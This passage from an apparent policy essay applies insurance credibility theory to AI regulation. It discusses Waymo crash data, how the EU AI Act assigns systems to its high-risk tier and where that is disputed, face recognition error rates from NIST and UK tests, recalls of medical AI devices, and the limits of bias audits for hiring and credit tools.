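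Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, dealt with this by revising the older rule to set a tolerance for errors in the class average as well as in the member's record. If the class average has a standard error of 10% and both tolerances are 5%, the member's record must get at least three-quarters of the weight. With claim sizes that vary as much as in their example, that requires more than 1,000 claims. If there are fewer, no value of Z meets both tolerances, and they say the insurer has no credibility. They give the example of insurance for a completely new type of event.

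AI regulators have neither loss-based averages for their tiers nor long records for individual systems. Baron and colleagues point out that two unreliable sources don't "magically" become reliable when combined. The combined estimate may still be the best available, but regulators shouldn't present it as precise.

### What one car's record is worth

In *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience of a Single Private Passenger Car* (1959), Bailey and Simon measured Z for individual cars. They used data from nearly every insurer in Canada outside Saskatchewan. These insurers grouped drivers by the number of years since their last accident. A claim-free driver's own record is zero, so the formula's estimate for that driver is (1 − Z) times the class average. Bailey and Simon found Z by measuring how far these drivers' later claims fell below the class average.

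The largest class covered cars driven for pleasure with no male driver under 25, and had about 3.3 million car-years of data. Drivers with at least one claim-free year had 4.6% fewer claims than the class average, which makes the credibility weight, Z, 0.046. Z was 0.068 for two claim-free years and 0.080 for three.

An accident changed the estimate much more. Drivers who had recently had one later had 48% more claims than average. This is consistent with a small Z, because one accident in a year is about twelve times the class average of 0.087 claims. Bailey and Simon calculated a Z of 0.043 from these drivers, nearly the same as from claim-free drivers. This is good evidence that one weight can work for both good and bad records.

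A Z of 0.046 after one year implies a K of about 21 years. If drivers' risks had been constant, Z should have been 0.088 after two claim-free years and 0.126 after three. The actual figure after three years was 0.080, more than a third lower than expected. Bailey and Simon thought drivers joining and leaving the class explained part of the shortfall. They suggested that the rest arose because a driver's chance of an accident changes over time or because a minority of drivers are much more accident-prone than the others. If risk does change, K isn't constant, and an insurer that relied on the formula would give long records too much weight.

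Individual records were also less informative in narrower classes. Records naturally carry more information in classes with more accidents, so Bailey and Simon divided the three-year credibility by the yearly claim frequency. This ratio was 0.92 in the broad class and between 0.54 and 0.61 in the four narrower ones. A member's own record adds less when the classification already separates risks well. By the same logic, experience rating should be most useful where a legal tier groups very different AI systems together.

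### Waymo's record in four cities

Self-driving cars are among the few AI systems with a public record of accidents, because US regulators require companies to report crashes. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used these reports to calculate credibility weights for the robotaxi company Waymo. The data cover 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, over about 116 million miles in four cities. The four cities make up the class, and the class average is their pooled rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

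| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

For Phoenix, the blended rate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37. Phoenix's 134 crashes over 46.62 million miles actually come to 2.87 per million, but the difference from 2.90 hardly matters. Austin has the highest observed rate but the fewest miles, so its record gets only 11.5% of the weight and its estimate falls from 10.15 to about 6.1. This is slightly below the estimate for San Francisco, whose observed rate is much lower.

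K can be calculated from any row of the table. Phoenix has 46.62 million miles and a Z of 0.455, so K is 46.62 × 0.545/0.455, or about 56 million miles. The other cities give the same answer to within rounding. A city therefore needs about 56 million miles for its own record to count as much as the pooled rate, and none of the four had that many.

This K depends heavily on how one measures random variation. Jang estimated that variation from how much crash rates differed between quarters and software versions within each city. If each city had a constant crash rate and its crashes followed a Poisson distribution, the same city totals would give a K of less than one million miles, and Austin's record would get about 90% of the weight. Austin had 74 crashes, far more than Poisson variation would plausibly produce when the pooled rate predicts about 41. The low weights are reasonable only if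 rates within a city are as unstable as Jang's estimate implies.

The mileage is also uncertain. Waymo's crash reports don't include miles, so Jang estimated the total for the period and divided it among the cities in proportion to all the miles Waymo had driven in each up to December 2025. Austin is the newest of the four services, so its share of recent miles was probably larger than its share of all miles. If so, its true crash rate was lower than 10.15, and discounting that figure was right, though because of an error in the mileage rather than chance.

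Jang also tested several models by using data from three cities to predict the number of crashes in the fourth. Each model's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual number, so scores closer to zero are better. A model that assumed one crash rate everywhere scored −133.16 in total, and one with a separate effect for each city scored −28.19. Phoenix alone accounted for −86.94 of the single-rate model's score, because that model gave almost all its probability to much higher numbers of crashes there.

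Jang's test shows that treating all members of a class as identical leads to badly overconfident predictions. A regulator that presumed equal risk across a tier could make the same mistake, even if its average for the tier was correct. The test doesn't show that blending a class average with an individual record works, because the models used none of the held-out city's own record, which amounts to a Z of zero. Jang's abstract also describes the losing model as "no pooling", but that model pooled everything.

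Jang tried to improve the predictions further by measuring how similar the cities' roads, population and past crashes were, so that the prediction for a new city would rely more on data from similar cities. These models scored about −30, no better than the simpler one. In Jang's simulations, detecting the benefit reliably took about twelve cities, even when the similarity measure was correct.

Software updates could make older data less useful for estimating a system's current risk. Jang argues that each release changes the risk suddenly, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly. In the fitted model, crash rates varied more between software versions than between cities, with standard deviations on a logarithmic scale of 1.02 for versions and 0.38 for cities. Taken at face value, this would mean that crashes under an old version are of little use in estimating the current version's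 crash rate.

But about 99% of the crash records have the same version label, so the comparison rests on a handful of crashes, and Jang acknowledges that mileage for each update would give a much better picture. Another reason for caution is that the model predicts between 0.2 and 3.9 crashes per million miles for a new service in Denver, entirely below Waymo's pooled rate of 5.59. This is probably because the model attributes most of the current crash rate to the dominant software version and then assumes a more typical version in the new city. Updates plausibly make old records less useful, but these data can't show how quickly.

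The study's K can't be applied to competing AI products because it reflects how much Waymo's crash rate varies from city to city. The differences between Waymo and a rival could be much larger or smaller. The reports also include crashes regardless of fault, and Jang's model ignores severity. Jang compares the reported rate of about 5.4 crashes per million miles with an earlier study's 0.43 liability claims per million miles. At those rates, Waymo would have to drive about twelve times as far to collect as many claims as crashes, so a record of liability claims would take much longer to become informative.

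### Credibility compared with machine learning

Insurers could replace the formula with machine learning. In *Adjusting Manual Rates to Own Experience*, Dutang, Spedicato and Guibert (2025) compared the two approaches on agricultural insurance data from a European insurer and the wider market. The market data covered 11 years, including the insurer's own five. The credibility models were hierarchical, which means they blended averages at several levels, from the whole market down to small groups of policies. The machine learning models were a deep neural network and gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. All the models predicted the insurer's claims for 2008, which was excluded from the data used to fit them.

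Boosting ranked risks best. It scored 0.940, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the researchers trained it on market data and then adjusted it to the insurer's own data. The best credibility model scored 0.934 and the best neural network 0.925. Boosting also had the smallest average error, about 10% below that of the best credibility model.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice between these two methods. The same type of credibility model scored 0.891 using the insurer's data alone. Adding market data raised the score by 0.043, and switching from credibility to boosting added another 0.006. The results cover one type of insurance in one test year, and the researchers warn that claims in this business fluctuate a lot from year to year. Still, the results suggest that a regulator would gain more from collecting comparable harm records across many vendors than from finding a better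 way to analyse one vendor's record.

Credibility models are slower to select than boosting models but easier to explain. Dutang and colleagues could fit a boosting model in about a minute, whereas checking all the candidate credibility models took up to 245 hours. Boosting needs separate tools to explain its predictions. A vendor that disputed a rating based on the basic credibility formula could see the class average, its own record and the weight on each, and redo the calculation by hand.

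## How use-based tiers assign systems

A credibility estimate starts from a class average, so it starts from the wrong number if the product is in the wrong class. A new product has no record of its own to correct the error. Under the AI Act, the company that provides a system normally chooses the system's class, and national authorities can check the choice. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this choice on 19 May 2026. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

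According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need a well-reasoned file. The Commission extended its consultation on the May draft to 23 July and said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, that draft still appears to be the latest text.

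The test starts with whether the product is an AI system. The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A script that copies text from one fixed field to another probably wouldn't qualify, and its vendor would then have no duties under the Act.

### Safety components and regulated products

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product.

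Engineers can easily get the AI Act's definition of a safety component wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues count 20 laws in the annex and point out that several of them define the term differently. Someone who knows the definition in machinery law might apply it to the AI Act and never notice the mistake.

The 2026 amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, narrowed this route because the European Parliament and Council thought the old definition could classify systems as high-risk when their risk didn't justify it. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance has no safety function, even inside a regulated product. In a surgical robot, software that stops the arm before it cuts an artery would have a safety function, but software that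 only shortens the set-up between operations would not.

The new definition should spare some harmless components needless duties. It also makes the classification depend more on what the manufacturer says a component is for.

Some product laws let a manufacturer choose an assessment procedure based on harmonised standards. The amendment also clarified that the manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains high-risk AI, so high-risk status doesn't automatically require assessment by an outside body.

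### The list of uses

Most disputes about software concern the other route, in Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The list is exhaustive, so a system is high-risk under this route only if it is intended for one of the specific uses listed, not just because someone uses it in one of the eight areas.

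The Commission can add uses to the list. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a new use must pose at least as much risk as those already listed. They describe the tiers as the result of an abstract risk assessment, in which legislators judged types of use without measuring any particular product.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft, human involvement can't change that purpose, so a vendor can't take a hiring tool off the list by requiring a recruiter to approve every rejection.

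Some boundaries depend on whom the system evaluates or who uses it. Software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is on the list, but software that scores companies is not, even if it also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan. Software that helps police investigate crime may be on the list, but an accounting firm's money-laundering detector is outside the law-enforcement category because the firm is meeting its own legal obligations. These boundaries are fairly easy to apply, as an actuary would want, but they don't depend on how often the software is wrong.

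Products with many uses, such as a chatbot advertised for any business task, are harder to place. Under the European Commission's draft, a product is high-risk if its materials present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the product to choose applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It thinks the presumption may be hard to avoid, since many providers mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

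The presumption could put a chatbot in the high-risk tier even if hardly anyone uses it for hiring. If the vendor excludes hiring throughout its materials but an employer uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the provider's duties because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose.

### The exception for minor tasks

A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act sets out four kinds of task that qualify, and a system needs to fit only one. For each kind, the European Commission's draft gives examples of systems that qualify and systems that don't.

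| Kind of task | Can be exempt | Not exempt on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling visa documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Reporting deviations in completed benefit checks | Suggesting a new outcome based on past decisions |
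| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim | Recommending an outcome for the claim |

The exception is a finer classification, not an individual assessment. Under the draft, a system that fits one of the four kinds of task counts as posing no significant risk, although some risk may remain and nobody separately assesses how much. In insurance terms, the Act splits the class of hiring software by task and presumes that one part of it poses no significant risk.

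A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting how well people will do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height isn't necessarily. The draft describes a tool that looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions. Such a tool could normally be exempt, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, even though it doesn't profile applicants.

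Vendors can't avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. If several AI components together materially influence a decision about a person, the draft treats them as one system. This includes AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

A provider that uses the exception must record its reasoning before the product goes on sale. The record should cover:

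- the system's intended purpose;
- why the system falls within a listed use;
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why;
- why it doesn't profile people.

The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the written record, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties. The 2026 amendment reduced the information required for registration but kept both registration and the written record.

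### Two recruitment tools

Suppose one vendor sells a tool that scores job applicants and gives recruiters a ranked list. Another sells a tool that only extracts the text of CVs and puts it into a standard format. Both tools infer something from their input, so assume both are AI systems. Neither is a safety component or a product covered by the laws in Annex I, so the product route doesn't apply.

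The ranking tool is on the list because its purpose is to select job applicants. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a very similar tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override its rankings. Under the draft guidelines, the exemptions for procedural and preparatory tasks don't cover systems that score people or recommend an outcome, so the tool's vendor couldn't claim one by arguing that ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision. The tool also predicts how well people would do a job, which is profiling, so it would be high-risk even without those limits on the exemptions.

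The CV tool is also within the listed use, since employers process applications with it. But it doesn't evaluate anyone, so it can qualify for the exception. The European Commission exempts a system that organises CV information in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites point (d) of Article 6(3), which covers preparatory tasks, instead of point (a). The product is exempt under either point, but its vendor has to record the right one.

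These are easy cases, but small changes to the CV tool would make it harder to classify. The Commission exempts a CV database that recruiters can search, but it considers a tool high-risk if it searches CV databases using a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. If the vendor added a search function that listed the best-matching applicants first, the CV tool would probably lose its exemption. Connecting the CV tool to the ranking tool could have the same effect, because the two might then count as a single system.

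The same kind of computation can also be classified differently depending on who controls it. A tool that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not on the list of high-risk uses. An employment agency's tool that matches candidates to vacancies is high-risk, even when it suggests jobs to jobseekers, because caseworkers may rely on its recommendations.

The exemption doesn't depend on how accurately the CV tool works. If the tool regularly lost foreign degrees, recruiters searching for those degrees wouldn't find the applicants who had them. The law would still have assigned the tool correctly, so this would be a proxy error, not an assignment error.

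### How often classifiers disagree

Errors in assigning tiers are difficult to measure because no court or authority has published the correct tiers for a large sample of real products. Researchers have instead studied whether people can decide on a tier, and whether different people choose the same one.

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute tried to classify 106 AI systems used by companies. Its experts called 18% high-risk and couldn't place 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been from 18% to 58%. The study mainly shows how unclear the proposed law was, because it predates the final text of the Act and the Commission's guidelines.

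In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five put a CV-ranking tool in the high-risk tier. They disagreed about a medical imaging tool that also predicts body statistics from scans. Three called it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one couldn't tell.

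The four experts who chose a tier for the imaging tool disagreed, so at least one was wrong if the tool has one correct tier. All five agreed on the CV tool and could still have been wrong, although the Commission's examples support their answer. The study can't provide a general error rate because it covers only two systems, and the researchers deliberately chose an imaging tool whose classification depended on a disputable fact. The experts were also ethicists, and lawyers might have agreed more or less often.

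The study also tested software that uses GPT-6 Astra, a language model, to extract facts from a system's documentation, then applies fixed rules to assign the tier. The software classified both systems as high-risk, which matched all five experts on the CV tool and three of the five on the imaging tool. It looked for 44 facts about each system but found only six for one and five for the other. A majority of the experts accepted every fact it proposed. The classifications could still depend on facts missing from the documents, which even a better language model couldn't extract.

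Lawyers also disagree about the Act, at least on a related task. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had six people with legal training assess whether excerpts from technical documents complied with the Act, with three people reading each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers considered this too low for strong conclusions.

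Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one of whom tended to score high and the other low. Without them, agreement rose to 0.786. This suggests that better guidance on how strict to be might help, although removing the people who disagree most usually raises agreement. Judging compliance is also a different task from choosing a tier, so the figure is only indirect evidence of how well lawyers would classify systems.

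For developers and other employees, the evidence is mostly about confidence. In the trial by Schnitzer and colleagues, observed participants were later asked about their confidence, and half of those who answered felt confident classifying a system with the web tool alone. Of the 67 people who worked independently, only six opened an expert's contact details. People who don't know they have misunderstood a term have little reason to ask for help. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues that focused on accuracy, but it used a draft of the Act.

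The automated classifier in the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* missed about 12% of high-risk cases in a set of invented scenarios. Its results in a real market would depend heavily on how common high-risk systems are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products are high-risk, and a classifier misses 12 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. The 45 wrongly flagged products would face needless duties and make up about a third of all those labelled high-risk. The 12 missed products would be fewer but might do more harm.

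These studies suggest that people can classify a standard hiring tool consistently but have more trouble with products near a boundary. They don't support a single figure for assignment error under the current law. They also don't show whether real vendors more often choose a tier that is too strict or too lenient, because no participant stood to save money by choosing the lower one.

### Disputes about the boundaries

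Some disagreements concern what the rules should cover. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the Actuarial Association of Europe's response to the draft guidelines. The association fears that undefined terms could bring standard actuarial techniques into the high-risk tier. It wants the Commission to confirm that mortality tables, generalised linear models (a common form of regression) and other transparent methods aren't AI systems.

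The association has found a real gap in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI. The guidelines exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns but, as Schnitzer and colleagues point out, don't define that phrase. An insurer may therefore be unsure whether a regression fitted to its claims data is AI. If it is, and the insurer uses it to price a person's life cover, the model probably evaluates that person's health. That would be profiling, so the insurer couldn't use the exception. The same regression could carry no duties or the full set, depending on how regulators interpret "limited capacity".

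A list of exempt methods would make the boundary much clearer, but the method is a questionable proxy for harm, since a regression can overcharge sick people just as a neural network can. Actuaries could reply that errors in a regression are easier to find, which is a reason for lighter duties but perhaps not for a full exemption.

The association also wants classification to depend on a system's autonomy and human oversight instead of the line of business. According to Hadjistyllis, the association thinks an actuary's formal approval should count as meaningful oversight. This conflicts with the Commission's draft, where oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and can't remove a system from the tier. The draft's approach seems safer when reviewers routinely accept what the software recommends, but it doesn't take careful review into account.

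Raposo, who objects more broadly to overregulation, thinks the 2026 amendment made cosmetic changes and mostly gave the EU more time. This is largely right for the listed uses. The amendment delayed the duties and simplified the registration of exempt systems, but it didn't change the four conditions for an exemption. Her view is less accurate for the product route, because the narrower definition of a safety component could remove some systems from the tier.

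Civil-society groups have the opposite worry, that the exception would let developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk. In 2023 more than 100 organisations called on legislators to remove it for this reason. The final Act limits that freedom through the profiling rule, the written record and registration. Under the European Commission's draft, however, providers would still be the first to assess whether the exception applies, and authorities would have to look for mistakes afterwards.

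The database won't show authorities every mistake. A vendor that uses the exception for an interview scheduler has to register it, but a vendor doesn't have to register a product it decides isn't on the list at all, such as the tool in the Commission's example that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording. If a vendor wrongly decides that a ranking tool isn't on the list, the tool won't appear in the database, and authorities would have to find it through complaints or their own investigations.

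South Korea deals with some of this uncertainty by letting companies ask the science ministry to confirm whether a system is "high-impact" under its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's rules, the Act lists areas of use, including hiring and loan decisions, but a system qualifies only if it may also significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Asking the ministry should reduce honest mistakes, although the ministry sees only the systems that companies bring to it.

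Colorado's AI act, as first enacted in 2024, defined a high-risk system by what it does when deployed. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as employment, housing, insurance and lending. Like the EU's law, it excluded narrow procedural tasks and some tools that detect patterns in past decisions. Under that definition, a general chatbot that an employer used to rank applicants could be high-risk regardless of how its vendor described it. The drawback is that the vendor might not know at the time of sale which customers' uses would make the product high-risk.

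## How much systems with the same use differ in harm

Proxy error is a serious problem only if products with the same use differ a lot in how much harm they do. Some of the best measurements of this difference come from face recognition, because dozens of vendors have submitted algorithms to the same tests.

### Face recognition algorithms

A face recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats them as showing the same person. This is a false match if they actually show different people. Verification makes a single comparison, such as between a traveller and a passport photo. Identification searches a whole database for an unknown face. The AI Act's high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as a police search for a suspect caught on camera, but not systems that only confirm a claimed identity.

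The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests both. For verification, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, it sets each algorithm's threshold separately so that all of them have the same overall false-match rate, 3 in 100,000. It then measures the rate within groups by comparing photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Algorithms with the same overall rate can still differ in how unevenly their errors are distributed across these groups.

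Systems with the same use differ a lot in harm. Paravision's *A Critical Choice* compares the vendor with the 25 vendors in NIST's test that missed the fewest genuine matches. Paravision's false-match rate in its worst group was 0.00086, or about 1 in 1,200. The highest worst-group rate among the 25 was more than 24 times that, or about 1 in 50. The comparison dates from June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*. Paravision chose a measure on which it came first, but the underlying results are NIST's.

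In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, reports false-match rates for a single algorithm at one fixed threshold. The rate was 1 in 24,000 for men aged 20 to 35 born in Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550, about 15 times as high, for men of the same age born in West Africa.

For identification, NIST built a database of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings and searched it with about 858,000 photographs from applications similar to visa applications. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines a false positive as a search that returns a candidate at or above the threshold when the person searched for isn't in the database.

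Grother's charts cover 38 algorithms, each at a threshold meant to give false positives in 0.2% of searches. For East Asian women, the share of searches that wrongly returned another East Asian woman ranged from about 0.06% to about 40% across algorithms, a ratio of roughly 600. The middle half of the algorithms had rates between about 3% and 10%, a ratio of three, so the extremes exaggerate how much typical algorithms differ. Still, all but one of the 38 exceeded the intended 0.2% for this group.

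NIST also highlights large gaps between groups. In one example, the false-positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women, while in another it was at most three times. Part of the gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances to return a false match. That could account for a factor of about three, but not 200. NIST warns that the rates don't carry over to other databases. Comparisons between algorithms are safer because they all searched the same database.

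### Two algorithms for the same police work

British police use face recognition to search custody photographs for the face of an unknown suspect. The AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, but this use would be high-risk in the EU. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested two algorithms for this work on the same photographs. It took about ten pictures each of 401 volunteers and searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs.

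The first algorithm, made by Cognitec, was used in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that, at a threshold of 0.9, it produced no false positives and found the right person in 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database. The second, made by Idemia, was meant for a new Home Office service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which it produced no false positives and found the right person in every search for someone who was in the database.

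The two algorithms' errors were also distributed differently across demographic groups. At a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's false-positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At a threshold that gave Idemia's algorithm an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the only statistically significant differences were between age groups. The rate was lowest among people aged 42 to 76, at 2.8%, and highest among those aged 21 to 29, at 8.2%.

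The ratio between Cognitec's rates for Black and White subjects is about 140, but it is imprecise. The whole test included only 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database, and even out of that total, the lower rate of 0.04% would mean fewer than two false positives. One more or one fewer would change the ratio a lot. Idemia had no false positives, but that result would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 0.1% even if all 3,914 searches were independent. The uncertainty is greater because they weren't independent, since each volunteer supplied several photographs.

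### How deployment changes the error rate

Some of the differences in harm come from the operator's choices, such as the match threshold, and a test of the algorithm alone can't capture these. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in Cognitec's algorithm in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The product and its intended purpose didn't change, so its tier under a law like the AI Act wouldn't have changed either.

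The size of the database also affects the risk of a false match. If a search works as a series of separate comparisons, its chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false-match rate for one comparison and N is the number of people in the database. The table applies this formula to Grother's rates for men born in Eastern Europe and West Africa, assuming that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person searched for.

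| People in the database | False positives at 1 in 24,000 | False positives at 1 in 1,550 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 6% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 48% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 34% | 99.8% | 3 |

The algorithm is usually right for both groups with 100 people, but with 10,000 it is nearly useless for one of them at this threshold, even though the ratio between the groups has shrunk. The ratio alone is therefore a poor measure of harm. NIST cautions that some algorithms don't search in this way, so only a separate test can establish their error rates. Database size may also affect the British results, because the Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, about 100 times as many as the test used.

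Operators also choose when to update. The police were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says later versions are more accurate and much less biased. If so, two police forces running different versions of the same product could have quite different error rates, and a regulator that judged the product by its newest version would underestimate the harm from the older one.

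Finally, people review the results. Police often set a search to return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. As Grother points out, the algorithm then returns wrong candidates every time the suspect isn't in the database, and a false accusation depends on whether the reviewers reject them. Training, fatigue and time pressure affect how well reviewers do this.

### Recalls of medical AI

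Researchers can compare medical devices by their recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk, but this hardly distinguishes AI devices from one another because nearly all of them are in Class II, the middle class. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* counts more than 878 AI devices in Class II by March 2024, and a list of all the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 has 903.

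Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied those 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. They compared two groups that partly reflect official views of risk, though they didn't compare FDA classes. The first group is eligible for review by an outside body accredited by the FDA, and the second, which includes devices with a high-risk profile and some new types, is ineligible. Manufacturers had recalled 4.1% of the ineligible devices and 5.5% of the eligible ones, so the group with more high-risk devices had a slightly lower recall rate. After adjustment for other factors, the ineligible devices looked riskier, but the result was also consistent with no difference.

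Three other ways of sorting the devices did better. The table combines some of the study's categories.

| Devices in the higher-recall group | Recalled | Recalled among the rest | Share of all 43 recalled devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical performance study, or no information about one | 30 of 398 (7.5%) | 13 of 505 (2.6%) | 70% |
| Software combined with a physical device | 29 of 239 (12.1%) | 14 of 664 (2.1%) | 67% |
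| Named in at least one of two safety databases | 21 of 77 (27.3%) | 22 of 826 (2.7%) | 49% |

The second row is a category, since anyone can see whether a product includes hardware. The other two rows use evidence about the individual device. Recall rates differed less by clinical evidence than by hardware. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other factors, devices with hardware had 4.45 times the recall rate of devices without it (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). Devices with no information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study (0.84 to 3.52). The paper's abstract presents missing clinical information as its main finding, but that interval includes 1, which would mean no difference in recall rate.

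A hardware category is an imperfect measure of AI risk because hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a short battery life and a faulty tilt mechanism as examples. Still, software issues caused 85 of the 113 recalls in that study.

Safety reports look like the best predictor, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar pattern. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of 36 devices with reported adverse events, but only 26 of 655 without any. However, Ren and colleagues counted every report published by August 2024, and some of these may have followed or announced a recall rather than predicted it. Also, about half of the recalled devices had no report in either database.

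*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls, and the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This makes it hard to rate devices on experience, because many faults appear before a device has much of a record.

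The recall data also mix product faults with usage problems. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 12 of the recalled devices and of software problems for 11, with some devices in both groups. A usage problem can mean that a hospital used the device on patients or in a setting it hadn't been tested for.

Evidence about individual systems seems to have predicted recalls better than official risk categories did, but a simple category outside the official scheme was about as useful as knowing whether a clinical study existed. These findings support using better proxies as much as abandoning categories.

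### Hiring and credit tools

Hiring tools are harder to compare than face recognition algorithms because it is often unclear which applicants should have been selected. NIST knows which photographs show the same person, but an auditor of a hiring tool usually knows only which applicants the tool selected.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools illustrates the difficulty. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use these tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The ratio measures disparity between groups, not how often the tool is wrong. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend towards a ratio of 1, meaning no disparity, but would often reject qualified people.

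Differences between published ratios can also arise by chance. Suppose many employers use equally fair tools that select 30% of men and 30% of women, and each audit covers 200 men and 200 women. About one audit in seven would produce a ratio below 0.8, which US regulators have long treated as a warning sign. Treating the spread of these ratios as a measure of how much the tools differ in bias would therefore be a mistake, since all of them are equally fair.

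Different employers also have different applicants, so a fair comparison would need to follow NIST's design and run the same applications through every product. To measure bias, an auditor could change only the name on each CV and see whether the score changed. To measure wrongful rejections, as in the earlier example of Tool A and Tool B, the auditor would also need an independent judgment of who was qualified.

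Lenders can only partly check a credit tool's accuracy, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to that person. If a tool rejects someone who would have repaid, the lender's data doesn't show the error. Two credit tools could therefore have the same default rate among approved borrowers even though one rejected many more creditworthy people.

### Why incident counts don't give rates

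Researchers could assign each recorded real-world incident to one of the AI Act's tiers and calculate what share came from uses outside the high-risk list. A large share would show that the list leaves out much of the recorded harm, but not that unlisted systems are riskier than listed ones.

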